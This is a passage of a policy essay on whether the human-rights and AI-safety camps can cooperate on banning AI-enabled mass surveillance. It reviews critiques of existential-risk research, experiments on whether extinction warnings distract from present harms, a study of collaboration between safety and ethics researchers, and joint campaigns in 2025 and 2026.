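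Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise existential-risk research more broadly, arguing that it is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that treats the loss of an enormously valuable future as the main tragedy of a catastrophe. They fear that problems not classed as existential risks will "dwindle into irrelevance". They also point out that Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would include a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress, which few rights campaigners would put in the same category as a permanent police state.

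Even so, Cremer and Kemp leave room for an alliance. They suggest that researchers could start by identifying dystopias that people with very different values would all reject. A permanent surveillance dictatorship is a good candidate, since people can oppose it without a theory about space settlement or future populations.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the safety camp's intellectual background. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to a set of ideas with roots in eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres has argued elsewhere that longtermism implies protecting future people even "at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people". If so, the rights camp would be relying on allies who might abandon today's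 victims to help a larger number of future people.

Ozy Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, quotes that passage and argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction within 30 years will give it priority, whatever their philosophy. Brennan adds that what is good for people now is usually good for humanity in the long run, and that large effective-altruist funders support both kinds of cause. This reply works well for most of a surveillance ban, because protecting today's dissidents also protects people who might resist a future dictator. It does not help when present and long-term interests conflict, as they would if mass surveillance could stop an engineered pandemic.

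Fear of catastrophe could also strengthen the governments that a ban is meant to restrain. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to threats by taking emergency powers and hiding how they use them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war had earlier justified exceptional military secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. If the threat were human extinction, the powers could be even more extreme. A campaign that taught the public to fear AI catastrophe might help a government argue for the surveillance that the campaign opposed.

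The safety camp can reply that permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so anyone who proposes surveillance to prevent extinction has to count the risk of tyranny too. This argument should restrain careful analysts, but a frightened parliament may approve the surveillance anyway. A ban based on rights would have a similar weakness, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to suspend many of its protections in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

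Cremer and Kemp write that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. If surveillance would do equally little against engineered pandemics, the rights and safety camps would have less to disagree about. Cremer and Kemp also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge proposals for reducing existential risk, because they would have to live with the consequences. An assembly could help with the camps' conflict by considering the exceptions to a surveillance ban before an emergency, when people have time to think.

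### Arming democracies against China

Amodei's plan to arm democracies with powerful AI while denying China advanced chips would make part of the safety camp an uneasy ally for the rights camp. A government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad. China's surveillance mainly harms people in China, and giving American intelligence agencies better AI would not free them. China might also see the build-up as a threat and respond with its own, even if both governments thought they were acting defensively.

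Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which argues that the urgency of beating China comes from a nationalist assumption that American AI would embody better values. They add that an AI arms race could be a risk factor in its own right, because it makes international cooperation harder and encourages developers to neglect safety.

Amodei argues that the country with the best AI might dominate all the others, so if democracies hold back, the least scrupulous government could become the dominant one. This is a serious argument if he is right about AI's military power. But to accept it, the rights camp would have to rely on the domestic legal limits he proposes, and the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" of Claude makes that harder.

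Others in the safety camp, such as Scher and colleagues, would prefer a treaty with China. Rights groups could work with them to limit the race, oppose Amodei on foreign intelligence, and still support his proposed domestic ban.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. The worry is that attention is limited, so warnings about the end of humanity leave less of it for discrimination or wrongful arrests.

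Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

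As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the June increase was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

Only the May experiment gave some sign of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger June experiment, their ratings were slightly higher, which could also be chance. On the whole, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms.

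Hoes and Gilardi do not directly test the argument about surveillance. They describe the existential narrative as one in which AI escapes human control, and their examples of immediate harms include bias and misinformation. A warning about permanent dictatorship might affect people differently, because it involves a harm that already exists. Participants in June thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so a campaign for a surveillance ban might persuade more voters by talking about wrongful arrests than about permanent dictatorship.

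Talk of extinction could still distract parliaments and foundations, even if it does not distract individuals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers political attention, and finds the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown. It might have grown faster without such talk, but that is hard to check. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

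Cremer and Kemp calculate that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the safety camp, had awarded $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. Nobody knows whether any of the money would otherwise have gone to groups that defend people against surveillance. Open Philanthropy might have spent it on fighting pandemics or malaria instead.

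### How much safety and ethics researchers work together

People who rarely work together may find it hard to draft a law together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. AI ethics studies bias, fairness and accountability, and overlaps with the rights camp. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from either field, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

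Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Even through a chain of five co-authorships, only 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so the gap between the fields is real, though modest by this measure.

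They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But shuffling the field labels only lowered this to 53%, so most of the concentration arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors. Individuals' work also overlaps more than the 83.1% figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

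The study offers little direct evidence about a surveillance ban. Many of the lawyers and campaigners in the rights camp do not publish at these conferences, and people can read each other's work or sign the same petition without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the obstacles to collaboration are more social and institutional than intellectual, because researchers in the two fields attend different conferences and have different funders.

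They do describe one intellectual obstacle that should be smaller for surveillance. Engineers sometimes complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. But it is easy to specify that the police must delete recordings after 30 days, or must get a warrant before searching a database of faces. Surveillance may therefore be a better subject for cooperation than many others in AI ethics.

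### Joint action in 2025 and 2026

Rights and safety advocates have campaigned together on military AI. Stix and Maas wrote in 2021 that activists, lawyers and groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, had cooperated on it for years. The clearest examples of joint action on surveillance in 2025 and 2026 are less focused than the work on military AI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave both rights and safety reasons for red lines but left governments to choose them. Its signatories therefore did not have to agree on a definition of mass surveillance or any exceptions to a ban, and they might not support the same law.

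Civil-liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google took the same side in the Anthropic case, but they were defending a company against government retaliation, not campaigning for a ban. The restriction at issue covered only Americans, which many in the rights camp would find too narrow.

Some human-rights organisations now use the safety camp's vocabulary for dangers other than surveillance. Türk spoke of existential risk in September 2026 without applying the term to surveillance. The Business and Human Rights Centre's opinion piece *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse* appeared later that month. A rights group that supports a halt to advanced AI could still oppose the safety camp over how to enforce it, if enforcement meant reading people's prompts.

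The rights and safety camps may have run smaller joint campaigns on surveillance itself. A larger one could start with state systems that read everyone's messages, because the two camps already want nearly the same law on them.
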